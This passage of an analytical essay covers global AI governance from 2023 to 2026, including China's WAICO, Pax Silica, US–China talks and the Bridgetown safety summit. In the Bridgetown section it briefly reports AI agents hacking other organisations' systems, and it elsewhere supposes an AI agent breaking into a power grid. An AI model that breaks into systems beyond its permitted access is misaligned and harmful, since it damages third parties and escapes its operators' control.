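| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Joined the talks; did not sign the ministers' statement |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | Proposed it |
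| September 2024 | Summit on military AI, Seoul | Attended; did not sign |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Signed |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Published it and proposed WAICO |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Signed |

President Xi Jinping announced the initiative on 18 October 2023, according to China's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). He was speaking at a forum of the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Five days later, China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the text to the Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

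The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for a greater voice for developing countries, decisions by consensus, and talks at the UN about a new international institution for AI. It opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which is almost certainly a reference to American export controls.

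#### Half inside at Bletchley

Two weeks later, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session at Bletchley. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), the Chinese delegation called for more representation for developing countries.

Accounts of the second day are harder to reconcile. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants, and that China was absent from the official handshakes and group photograph. But China's science ministry said the next day that Wu had attended the ministerial meeting. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also reports that he attended closed meetings of government leaders that day, which nobody publicly acknowledged at the time. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post says that Chinese officials attended on both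 days but were not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks. These accounts can all be true because the day included several meetings. Britain apparently wanted China to attend without drawing public attention to it. The former prime minister Liz Truss had written to her successor, Rishi Sunak, that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed there.

Membership of the testing group mattered more than a place in the photograph. In its statement on the session, the UK government described governments working with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China plainly had the capabilities. The ten companies and company divisions at the session were also all Western, so the plan for testing new models before release covered no Chinese ones.

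#### Signing some texts and writing others

In Seoul the following May, China took part in the talks but did not sign the ministers' statement (Landi, 2024, *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*). The signatories promised to develop common thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk. China may have objected to thresholds that could one day constrain its companies, or to building on a declaration that the inner group's leaders had adopted without it.

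China then had more success at the UN. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus, and the United States co-sponsored it. China and Zambia also chair a "Group of Friends" on capacity-building, which Basu says is made up of eighty countries and UN entities. In September 2024 China joined nearly 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul but did not sign its non-binding "Blueprint for Action", according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

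*China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (Kong, 2025) describes China as taking part in the AI summits while using its own platforms, such as the Belt and Road, to build agreement on AI. China went further in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), released at the same conference, calls the UN "the main channel" and supports both the scientific panel and the UN Dialogue. Its other proposals include joint laboratories and platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. The plan does not mention WAICO.

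China stayed in both the summits and the UN while building these alternatives. It has signed three of the four summit declarations, as many as the United States. At the UN, it backed the scientific panel appointments that the United States opposed.

### Did exclusion cause it?

The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane gave the best-known account of rival regimes in "Contested Multilateralism" (2014). A regime is the set of rules and organisations that govern a subject. In their account, a coalition that is dissatisfied with an existing institution, can't get it changed and has an alternative will move its efforts to another body whose rules conflict with or substantially modify the existing ones. Morse and Keohane call this "regime shifting" when the other body already exists, and "competitive regime creation" when the coalition founds a new one.

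One of their cases is the International Renewable Energy Agency, founded in 2009. Germany belonged to the International Energy Agency but thought it gave too little attention to renewable energy, so Germany led the campaign for a new agency. Dissatisfaction was enough to make Germany act, and exclusion is only one possible cause of dissatisfaction.

China did much of what Morse and Keohane describe. It asked for changes at Bletchley, took its proposals to the UN, where it has an equal vote, and then proposed a new organisation, WAICO. Their account fits less well in other ways. The summits have no permanent rules for a rival to contest, and China has supported the main UN bodies on AI instead of trying to replace them. WAICO would be a rival in their sense only if it adopted rules that conflict with existing ones.

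On another view, China would have sought a leading role however other states had treated it. Basu leans towards this view, arguing that China, like any leading power, wants global rules to resemble its domestic ones, and traces its AI diplomacy to a distrust of American-led internet governance that began in the 1990s. China's ambition in AI also predates the summits. In its 2017 plan for the industry, translated in DigiChina's *China's ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), the government told AI companies to lead or join the writing of international standards. Before its AI initiative, China had also announced a Global Development Initiative in 2021, a Global Security Initiative in 2022 and a Global Civilization Initiative in early 2023, the last without having been excluded from a summit on that subject.

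#### What the dates show

China announced its initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the second day at Bletchley, so Britain's handling of that day can't have caused it. China may have expected a limited role, but it also had an older grievance. The United States had banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and it announced tighter rules the day before Xi's speech, according to the International Business Times. The tighter rules came too late to prompt the initiative, but the 2022 ban left plenty of time to draft one. That grievance was about access to chips rather than exclusion from agenda-setting, so a seat in every AI forum would not have removed it.

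The events of 2025 are more informative. China's position in the forums was improving, since the Paris summit had put access to AI first and the UN was setting up bodies in which China would have an equal seat. If exclusion were the main reason China wanted to found its own organisation, its interest should have faded. Instead it proposed WAICO, five months after the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration. This fits better with Basu's argument that the American retreat from international institutions left an opening. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a government needs time to prepare an organisation and China may have decided on WAICO in 2023 or 2024, before its position improved. China was also still excluded from the safety institute network.

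The United States founded Pax Silica in December 2025 even though nobody had excluded it from AI governance. Powerful states seem to like having their own groupings, regardless of how they have fared in those led by others.

#### What would settle it

Chinese planning papers would be the most useful evidence on whether exclusion led China to propose an AI organisation. A draft of the proposal from before October 2022 would be strong evidence that it did not, but such papers are unlikely to become public soon.

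If the safety institute network offered China membership and a share in designing its tests, China's response would help show why it supports WAICO. If Morse and Keohane's account explains China's behaviour, and the network was an important part of its grievance, China should then put less effort into WAICO. If China mainly wants to lead, it would join the network and continue with WAICO as before.

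WAICO's rules are also evidence of its founder's motives. A state that only resented closed groups would presumably not give itself special powers over the staff, the money or the agenda, so such powers would suggest that it also wanted leadership. But this test is imperfect, because a state that pays most of the costs would probably want some control whatever its motive.

On the present evidence, China would probably have founded something like WAICO even without being excluded. Exclusion probably had more effect on how China presented the organisation. Many governments outside the inner group at Bletchley can agree with a complaint about exclusive groups, but fewer would join an organisation whose stated purpose was Chinese leadership.

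### India and the nuclear suppliers

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The test did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because India had refused to sign it. India considered the treaty discriminatory because it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967.

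Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year to agree on limits for nuclear exports. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India had prompted the group's creation but had no part in it. India carried on alone, building its own reactors and testing weapons again in 1998, but it had little uranium, and by the mid-2000s its power stations were running well below capacity.

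In 2008, under strong American pressure, the group's members exempted India from their main export restriction. In return, India separated its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, opened the civilian ones to international inspection and repeated its promise not to test. India formally applied to join the group in 2016. China objected that India had not signed the treaty, and because the group decides by consensus, India did not get in.

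India's case supports the idea that a developer state can hold out for better terms. India got most of the trade it wanted without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons, though it had to wait 34 years. The case also shows that an excluded developer doesn't necessarily found a rival organisation. India had few nuclear goods to offer other countries, and the group's members controlled what it needed.

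The comparison between the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the AI summits fails in several places. The suppliers formed their group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, whereas Britain did not create the summits in response to China. The suppliers also controlled uranium and reactors, while the summits control nothing that China needs. American chip controls are a closer parallel, and China's position under them does look somewhat like India's, with home production, shortages and repeated requests for the restrictions to end. Even this parallel is limited, because inspectors can count fuel rods but nobody can count the copies of a model once a company has published its weights.

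### China's own space station

China itself was left out of the International Space Station. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries signed the agreement on the station in 1998. Chinese officials said in 2007 that they hoped to take part, but the partners never admitted China, and in 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with it. China launched the first part of its own station, Tiangong, in 2021 and completed it the next year.

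China's leaders approved a crewed space programme in 1992, six years before the agreement on the international station, and the programme's last stage was a space station. Exclusion therefore can't explain the original decision. It may explain why China never replaced that plan with a share in the international station, and why it had to develop so much of the technology alone. In AI, too, the ambition to lead came before the summits.

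China also opened its Tiangong space station to other countries. In 2019, China and the UN's space office selected nine experiments involving institutions from 17 countries, including several developing countries with no realistic prospect of building their own station. This is the clearest precedent for a state using technology it developed to form partnerships.

The comparison with the space station is limited because excluding China from AI governance has a greater effect on other countries. Apart from the risk of collisions and debris, two space stations can orbit the Earth without making each other less safe, so the partners lost little by leaving China out. A safety test that covers American models but omits Chinese ones leaves a gap that affects people in every country where the Chinese models run. One country can also build a space station by itself, but a common rule requires other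 countries to agree.

### When developer states talk only to each other

If excluding a state that builds AI does harm, the obvious remedy is for the states that build it to talk to each other. The United States and China did so three times at presidential level in 2026. The risk is that the two largest AI powers will make decisions between themselves that other countries then have to accept.

In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), the China specialist Ryan Hass calls the Biden administration's only AI dialogue with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived expecting different agendas. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held about eight hours of preparatory talks in New York, and Xi then visited Washington.

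According to a White House fact sheet cited in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two governments would hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, open a channel for reporting serious incidents, and refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xi was still speaking of "artificial intelligence" in November, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The fact sheet did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) contrasts this with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

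By mid-November the channel was still not working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

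Other governments therefore can't read what may be the most important understanding on military AI so far, let alone propose changes to it. They also can't raise the subject in the UN Dialogue, because its mandate excludes military uses. Something similar happened in 2024, when China declined to sign the Seoul blueprint, which said that humans should make the key decisions on nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed much the same principle at a meeting in Lima. China may have objected to the blueprint's sections on other military uses, but it was evidently willing to agree with one other nuclear power on a point it would not sign together with dozens of countries.

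#### The case for talking in pairs

Some matters concern two states more than the rest. If a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally breaks into an American power grid, a quick message between the two governments could prevent a military response, and including 191 other governments would slow it down. David Edelman, who speaks with Hass on the podcast, expects US–China talks to stay at the forefront because the two countries have the most to gain and lose. The Indian Express draws a similar lesson from UN talks on cybersecurity, where common norms were achievable only when the main adversaries took part. China's Global Times' *What can China-US cooperation contribute to the exploration of AI governance* (2026) argues that the dialogue also helps third countries by reducing miscalculation. This argument is convenient for China, but a war between the two countries would hurt everyone.

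It is weaker for the other items on the agenda. In Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), Bessent says he expects the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If they also agreed on what counts as dangerous, their thresholds would apply to most of the world's leading models, and a health ministry in Tanzania would receive results from a test it had even less chance to influence than those run by the safety institute network. Edelman says countries with few resources already feel they are "receivers, not givers" of AI rules.

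Wealthier countries have the same problem. The Brussels Times complains that Europe is not part of the conversation. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the EU called for common standards, mandatory testing and intergovernmental reporting of serious incidents, but neither the United States nor China signed. The American speaker at the UN Dialogue in July ranked below those leaders. Tanner and colleagues identify the speaker as a senior adviser from the White House science office.

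Talks between the United States and China have so far produced little for other states to be excluded from. The two governments have agreed on a channel that was not operating in mid-November and an unwritten understanding, and they remain deeply suspicious of each other. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again. In July, Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) had predicted that the talks would produce only "toothless" clauses and accused the United States of using them to promote global rules that suited itself. Trump and Xi expect to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

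If the talks succeed, excluded states may have less influence over the result than they had over the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of that treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons then obtained several changes, including an article that obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. They could do this because the two powers needed their signatures. An incident channel, or a private agreement on how to test models, needs only the consent of the two countries negotiating it.

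## Smaller states between an American and a Chinese camp

While the United States and China were holding talks in 2026, both were recruiting other governments. China's WAICO is a formal organisation whose founding treaty 38 countries have signed. Pax Silica is a looser American-led coalition with 25 signatories. Smaller states that felt ignored at the AI summits can now join either group, or both, as Kazakhstan has done.

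### WAICO's rules

Magliveras (2026) examines WAICO's founding agreement article by article. The agreement restricts WAICO to civilian AI, so autonomous weapons are off its agenda, as they are at the UN Dialogue. WAICO's purposes are to make AI available to everyone, widen cooperation, close the gap in access between countries and deal jointly with the risks. Its functions include capacity-building and matching members that need AI products with members that can supply them. It is also supposed to align members' strategies, rules and technical standards. If members take that function seriously, it will give WAICO most of its power, because companies and regulators would have to follow the standards.

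Any state can apply, and the agreement sets no criteria. The Council has to approve each application. It tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision, provided two-thirds of all members attend. Magliveras mentions no veto or reserved seat for China.

With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision. If all 38 voted, any 13 could block one. With the original 29 members, the quorum would be 20 and a two-thirds majority of that quorum would be 14, though Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough. Fewer votes could be enough if some members abstained, since "present and voting" usually excludes abstentions.

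Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes of countries and an extra one for the least developed. This should keep fees low for poor members. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, as long as it doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore fund the programmes it prefers if the Council agreed.

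A WAICO member can leave with a year's written notice, but must still pay what it owes. Because states will be able to formally withdraw from WAICO, unlike from the AI summits, the effects of exclusion and influence should eventually become easier to study.

The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could start with three members, two of whom would form a quorum, and that a single vote could then carry a decision. This would require the other member to abstain, because a two-thirds majority of two votes means both. China ratified first, in early November, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The Russian government has also accepted the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but it gives the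 same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement and may mix up the two. China and Russia account for only two of the three required ratifications, and the other signatories are committed to very little until they ratify.

### Who joined

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's 29 founders and eight states that signed soon afterwards. It was published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

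| Region | Founders, 16 July 2026 | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
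| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The total had reached 38 by late August, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, and China's foreign ministry gave the same figure in November. The counts below use the 37 states that SESEC names.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these states have nearly half the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. Many other governments sent representatives to Shanghai but did not sign. The conference that opened there the day after the signing had official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

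Thirteen African states have signed the WAICO agreement, one more than endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at India's summit. Only Ethiopia, Kenya, Mozambique, Senegal and Tanzania did both. Togo and South Africa did not endorse the declaration but have signed the WAICO agreement, and Togo sent its digital minister to do so. Their missing signatures in February therefore did not mean that they had lost interest in AI diplomacy.

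### Measuring the gap that WAICO is meant to fill

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, argue that WAICO was designed for an empty place among AI institutions. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In June, a month before the signing, they coded fifteen institutions and agreements by who may join and what each one emphasises. They gave each text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles, then combined five of these scores:

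orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A separate score from 0 to 2 measures how much weight a text gives to closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

| Institution or agreement | Who may join | Orientation | Weight on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 2 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 2 |
| African Union AI strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 2 |
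| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 | 2 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 2 |
| Seoul summit | Club | −0.5 | 1 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0 |
| GPAI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 1 |
| Safety institute network | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0 |
| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0 |

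None of the eight Western or like-minded bodies put development at the centre. Six scored 0 and two scored 1. Six of the other seven scored 2, and the guide by ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, scored 1. Of the fifteen, only WAICO and China's own 2023 initiative were open to any state and also leaned strongly towards sovereignty and development. Since the initiative is only a declaration, Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation holds this position.

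The broad contrast is probably right, because it matches what governments asked for before the Geneva meeting and what Britain put on the Bletchley programme, but the details are less certain. Three principles add to the score and two subtract from it, so the scale runs from −2 to +3, and a text that fully emphasised all five would score +1. UNESCO's +1.0 could therefore reflect a lean towards development or full emphasis on all five principles. The sample includes the Bletchley and Seoul summits but omits Paris and New Delhi, which both put access to AI first. Adding them would make the existing forums look less neglectful. Bletchley's 0 for development is harsh, given that its declaration supported helping developing countries build AI capacity.

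Other researchers might have scored the texts differently. Guey and colleagues did not test how closely a second coder would agree with them. They describe such a test as a natural next step and have published their data, so others could run it. One of their scores is already out of date. They gave WAICO 1 out of 5 for how much of its institutional structure existed, but the July agreement provides for a secretariat, voting rules, membership and a budget.

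#### Three predictions

Guey and colleagues made three predictions about the finished organisation. One was that its members would be mostly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. This was correct. None of the 37 members belongs to the OECD, and only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

They also expected WAICO to admit states without a test of their values or political system, and the agreement contains no such test. The Council could still turn a state down for political reasons, since it has to approve each applicant and the agreement doesn't limit its grounds for refusing.

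Finally, they predicted little overlap with GPAI. At least three states, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, belong to both GPAI and WAICO, a small share of either body. Serbia fits poorly with the idea of two opposing camps, because it hosted GPAI's summit in December 2024 and helped found WAICO nineteen months later.

All three predictions hold, but they were fairly safe because China had already promised open membership and rich American allies were never likely to join. That they hold also doesn't show why states joined, since a government might sign to support a development agenda, to improve relations with China, or both.

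### Pax Silica and the draft letter

The Pax Silica coalition began in December 2025 with seven founders: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* reports that the coalition gives members access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects and pushes them towards joint projects and coordinated export controls. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate American text, the AI Opportunity Statement, which was largely symbolic.

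On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to those 35 countries. Officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warned against "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not mention China or WAICO, but a US official told Reuters that the letter was meant to make clear "you can't have it both ways". Since only 25 countries had signed the Pax Silica declaration, at least ten of the 35 had signed only the symbolic statement. Officials would have been asking those governments to give up WAICO before they had gained much from the American side.

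Washington had not sent the letter when The Next Web reported on it again later in August, and it is unclear whether it did so afterwards. The published number of WAICO signatories was 38 in both August and November, which suggests that no state had left, but also that growth had stopped. News of the draft could have deterred some governments even if no letter arrived, or the most willing states may have signed first. The foreign ministry was also counting founding members, so its figure might not have included later ones. In November, VOA reported, the United States signed a supply-chain accord with nine partners, far fewer than the 35.

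If smaller states had to choose between the camps, the effect on each state would depend on how much either camp wanted it. The earlier model can illustrate this, again with invented numbers. Suppose each camp's programme is 3 points from what a state wants, and the state loses 4 points for each camp it stays out of. It then gains 1 point by joining one camp or 2 by joining both, so having to choose loses it 1 point. A state with rare minerals might get that point back, or more, because both camps would have a reason to improve their offers. A state that neither camp particularly needs would be worse off.

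### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is the only country Reuters knew to have joined both groupings. It joined Pax Silica in June, as the first Central Asian member, and co-founded WAICO a month later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the Shanghai conference and said that WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*.

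Access to technology and investment explains the American half of this choice well, but it explains joining WAICO less well. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, and Pax Silica connects it with countries that want to buy them and invest. Kazakhstan can already download Chinese open-weight models without joining WAICO, and China has been weighing limits on foreign access to its best models. Membership might bring training or cheaper infrastructure. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places, but even if they all went to WAICO's other members, each country would get only about 135.

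Security is probably the better explanation for Kazakhstan's decision to join WAICO. Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China and has a military alliance with Russia, so refusing to join an organisation backed by both neighbours could have been riskier than signing. This is an inference from geography, although Kazakhstan has tried to balance the large powers around it since independence.

Smaller states show little sign of resentment over exclusion, since a government that joins the American grouping one month and the Chinese one the next doesn't seem to be protesting against either.

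### South-East Asia

Seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed the WAICO agreement. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar were founders, and Brunei and Vietnam followed on 31 July. The Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste are not among the 37 signatories.

This division matches military ties to the United States fairly well. The Philippines and Thailand are American treaty allies, and Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, also has close defence ties with Washington. The division matches disputes with China poorly, since Brunei, Malaysia and Vietnam all signed despite having claims in the South China Sea that conflict with China's. Vietnam may have been more cautious than the others. It was represented by the acting head of its embassy in Beijing, while Brunei sent a minister, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign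 Representatives* (2026). But an acting head may sign simply because the ambassador is away.

Access probably mattered most to the poorer members. Laos already had an AI cooperation centre with China. Singapore has less to gain, since it can afford its own computing power and already leads technical work in the safety institute network. Malaysia is in between. Its data centres use American chips, so it has strong reasons to stay on good terms with both countries, and joining WAICO could jeopardise those relations if Washington insists that it choose a side.

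Comparing Indonesia and the Philippines is a small test of whether exclusion matters. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration and neither was in the testing group, so their positions at the first summit were similar. Indonesia became a founder of WAICO, but the Philippines did not join. Something other than exclusion must explain the difference, and the most obvious candidate is the Philippines' alliance with the United States.

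### India

India is the only one of the five original BRICS countries not on the list of WAICO members. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026, during the summit it hosted.

India has several security reasons for this choice. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly battle on the Himalayan border in 2020, China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Pakistan is a founder of WAICO. Access to technology is another reason, since American companies are investing heavily in Indian data centres, while India has banned many Chinese apps since the border clash.

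Grievance over exclusion is not enough on its own to send a state to a rival organisation. India was outside the inner groups at Bletchley and Seoul, but it later gained influence over AI diplomacy as a summit host. Because it can set its own agenda, it has less reason to adopt one written in Shanghai.

The governments that complained in September about rules made elsewhere are also divided. Pakistan and South Africa belong to WAICO, while Barbados, Belize and the Democratic Republic of the Congo do not. Pakistan buys most of its imported weapons from China, and South Africa is in BRICS, so both had reasons to join besides exclusion. Exclusion may have made WAICO's invitation more attractive, but access and security explain most of their decision to join.

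### More influence, or another agenda setter?

Smaller states' influence in WAICO will depend on more than their votes. Formally, they have stronger rights there than at the AI summits. They vote on decisions, can outvote China if consensus fails, and elect the Council's chair with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Guey and colleagues think WAICO could become a caucus where developing countries agree on a common position before taking it to larger forums. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have the diplomats to lead such a caucus without waiting for China.

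So far, though, China has set the agenda. Magliveras calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". The eight states that signed after the ceremony had to accept a finished text, as did the Central American states that joined Pax Silica late. The staff who prepare papers for WAICO's Council will work at its headquarters in Shanghai. If Steinberg's account of world trade also applies to WAICO, the formal voting rule will matter less than who writes the drafts and whose market the others need.

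This could happen through the plan to match supply with demand. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, so much of the supply would probably come from China. A ministry that uses Chinese models, cloud services and training may find it easiest to adopt Chinese standards as well, even if the Council never votes on them. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of China-led standards.

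Some decisions are also outside the Council's power. If Beijing restricted foreign access to China's leading models, Chinese companies would have to follow Chinese law even if the other members passed a resolution against the restriction by a large majority. Pax Silica's members are in the same position with American chips.

A smaller state can still be better off with a new agenda setter whose programme is closer to what it wants. In the model, a state that wants 8 prefers a programme at 7 to one at 2, even if it has no say in either. Many governments asked for capacity-building, which WAICO puts first, and they may reasonably care more about getting it than about who drafted the agreement. The danger is that the programme could move away from what they want once their hospitals and ministries depend on Chinese systems and leaving has become expensive.

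The competition between the two camps gives smaller states some protection against this, as long as they can belong to both or credibly threaten to switch. Kenya is well placed to use that competition because it is a founding member of both WAICO and the safety institute network, and its staff have already built fraud tests for AI agents. If Kenya proposed joint testing of Chinese models in Kiswahili and the Council put it on the programme, with access to the models before release, that would be good evidence that a smaller member can shape WAICO's agenda, because the results could hurt Chinese developers.

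## How smaller states have put their own questions on the agenda

Smaller states have got their own subjects discussed mainly by hosting a meeting, chairing one, acting as a bloc, or setting conditions on what they buy. Barbados, which has about 280,000 people, tried both hosting a meeting and setting conditions on what it buys on the same day in November 2026.

### Hosting: the Bridgetown summit

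Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. It followed several incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

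On 16 September a reporter asked Guterres whether the General Assembly's debate the following week was the right occasion for a summit on AI. Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that he said there was no time to prepare one, but that a "serious international summit" would make sense at the right moment. The United States was unlikely to offer to host it, since Donald Trump had that week called the threat of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so he could not wait long for a larger country to host.

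In an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, explains the choice of Barbados for the summit. Barbados has long argued that the countries most exposed to a global problem should help shape the response. Gill also wanted to broaden a debate that usually centres on the countries developing the most advanced AI systems, because AI can do harm wherever people use it without safeguards.

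#### Who came, and what they discussed

Advance estimates of attendance ranged from about 150 to more than 250, perhaps because people could also take part online. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a reprint of a UN News preview, lists ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel, which met in Barbados at the same time. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts. French President Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft President Brad Smith sent video messages.

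The Bridgetown summit held two roundtables. The first covered managing risk across borders, including how to evaluate models, learn from incidents and prepare for emergencies. The second covered access, inclusion, and the languages and cultures that AI systems represent. The Emirati minister Noura Al Kaabi, for example, presented a model built for her country's dialect, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). Safety and access therefore had one roundtable each, whereas four of Britain's five objectives at Bletchley concerned frontier risk. As in Geneva, military AI was not on the programme.

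Gill's figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. They don't show how large or skilled the teams are. The World Bank classes Barbados as high-income, but a country of its size can't staff a large team.

#### The call and the fund

The hosts closed with the "Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity". The UN had not planned a negotiated outcome, so no government had to accept the wording. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes it as a political appeal without firm financial commitments and finds no evidence of promises from Washington or Beijing.

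Guterres described his request to governments in two ways. In his speech, he asked them to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight, as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports. At the closing press conference, he said the call from Bridgetown was for states to "begin discussions" on one, according to RTTNews' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). The second request is much easier to meet, since a single session in New York next May could satisfy it.

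Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply them. Gill described it as neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems and might insure against some of the remaining risk.

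In July Annalena Baerbock could not say how large the proposed Global Fund for AI would be. The Bridgetown text sets a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges but names no donors. That target is less than 1% of the private investment in AI infrastructure that Guterres had cited in Geneva. Divided equally among the roughly 130 low- and middle-income countries, it would be about $23 million each. To get more from the money, participants proposed that neighbouring countries share a pool of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that governments, businesses and philanthropies would provide the processors together.

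A host can also attract offers from guests. When South Africa hosted the G20 in November 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI computing power, expertise and services in Africa (Ghanem, 2025, *UAE announces $1 billion initiative to expand AI infrastructure across Africa*). The UAE, which builds its own models, is not a G20 member and attended as a guest. But it was already one of Africa's largest investors and might have made the offer anyway.

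### Chairing

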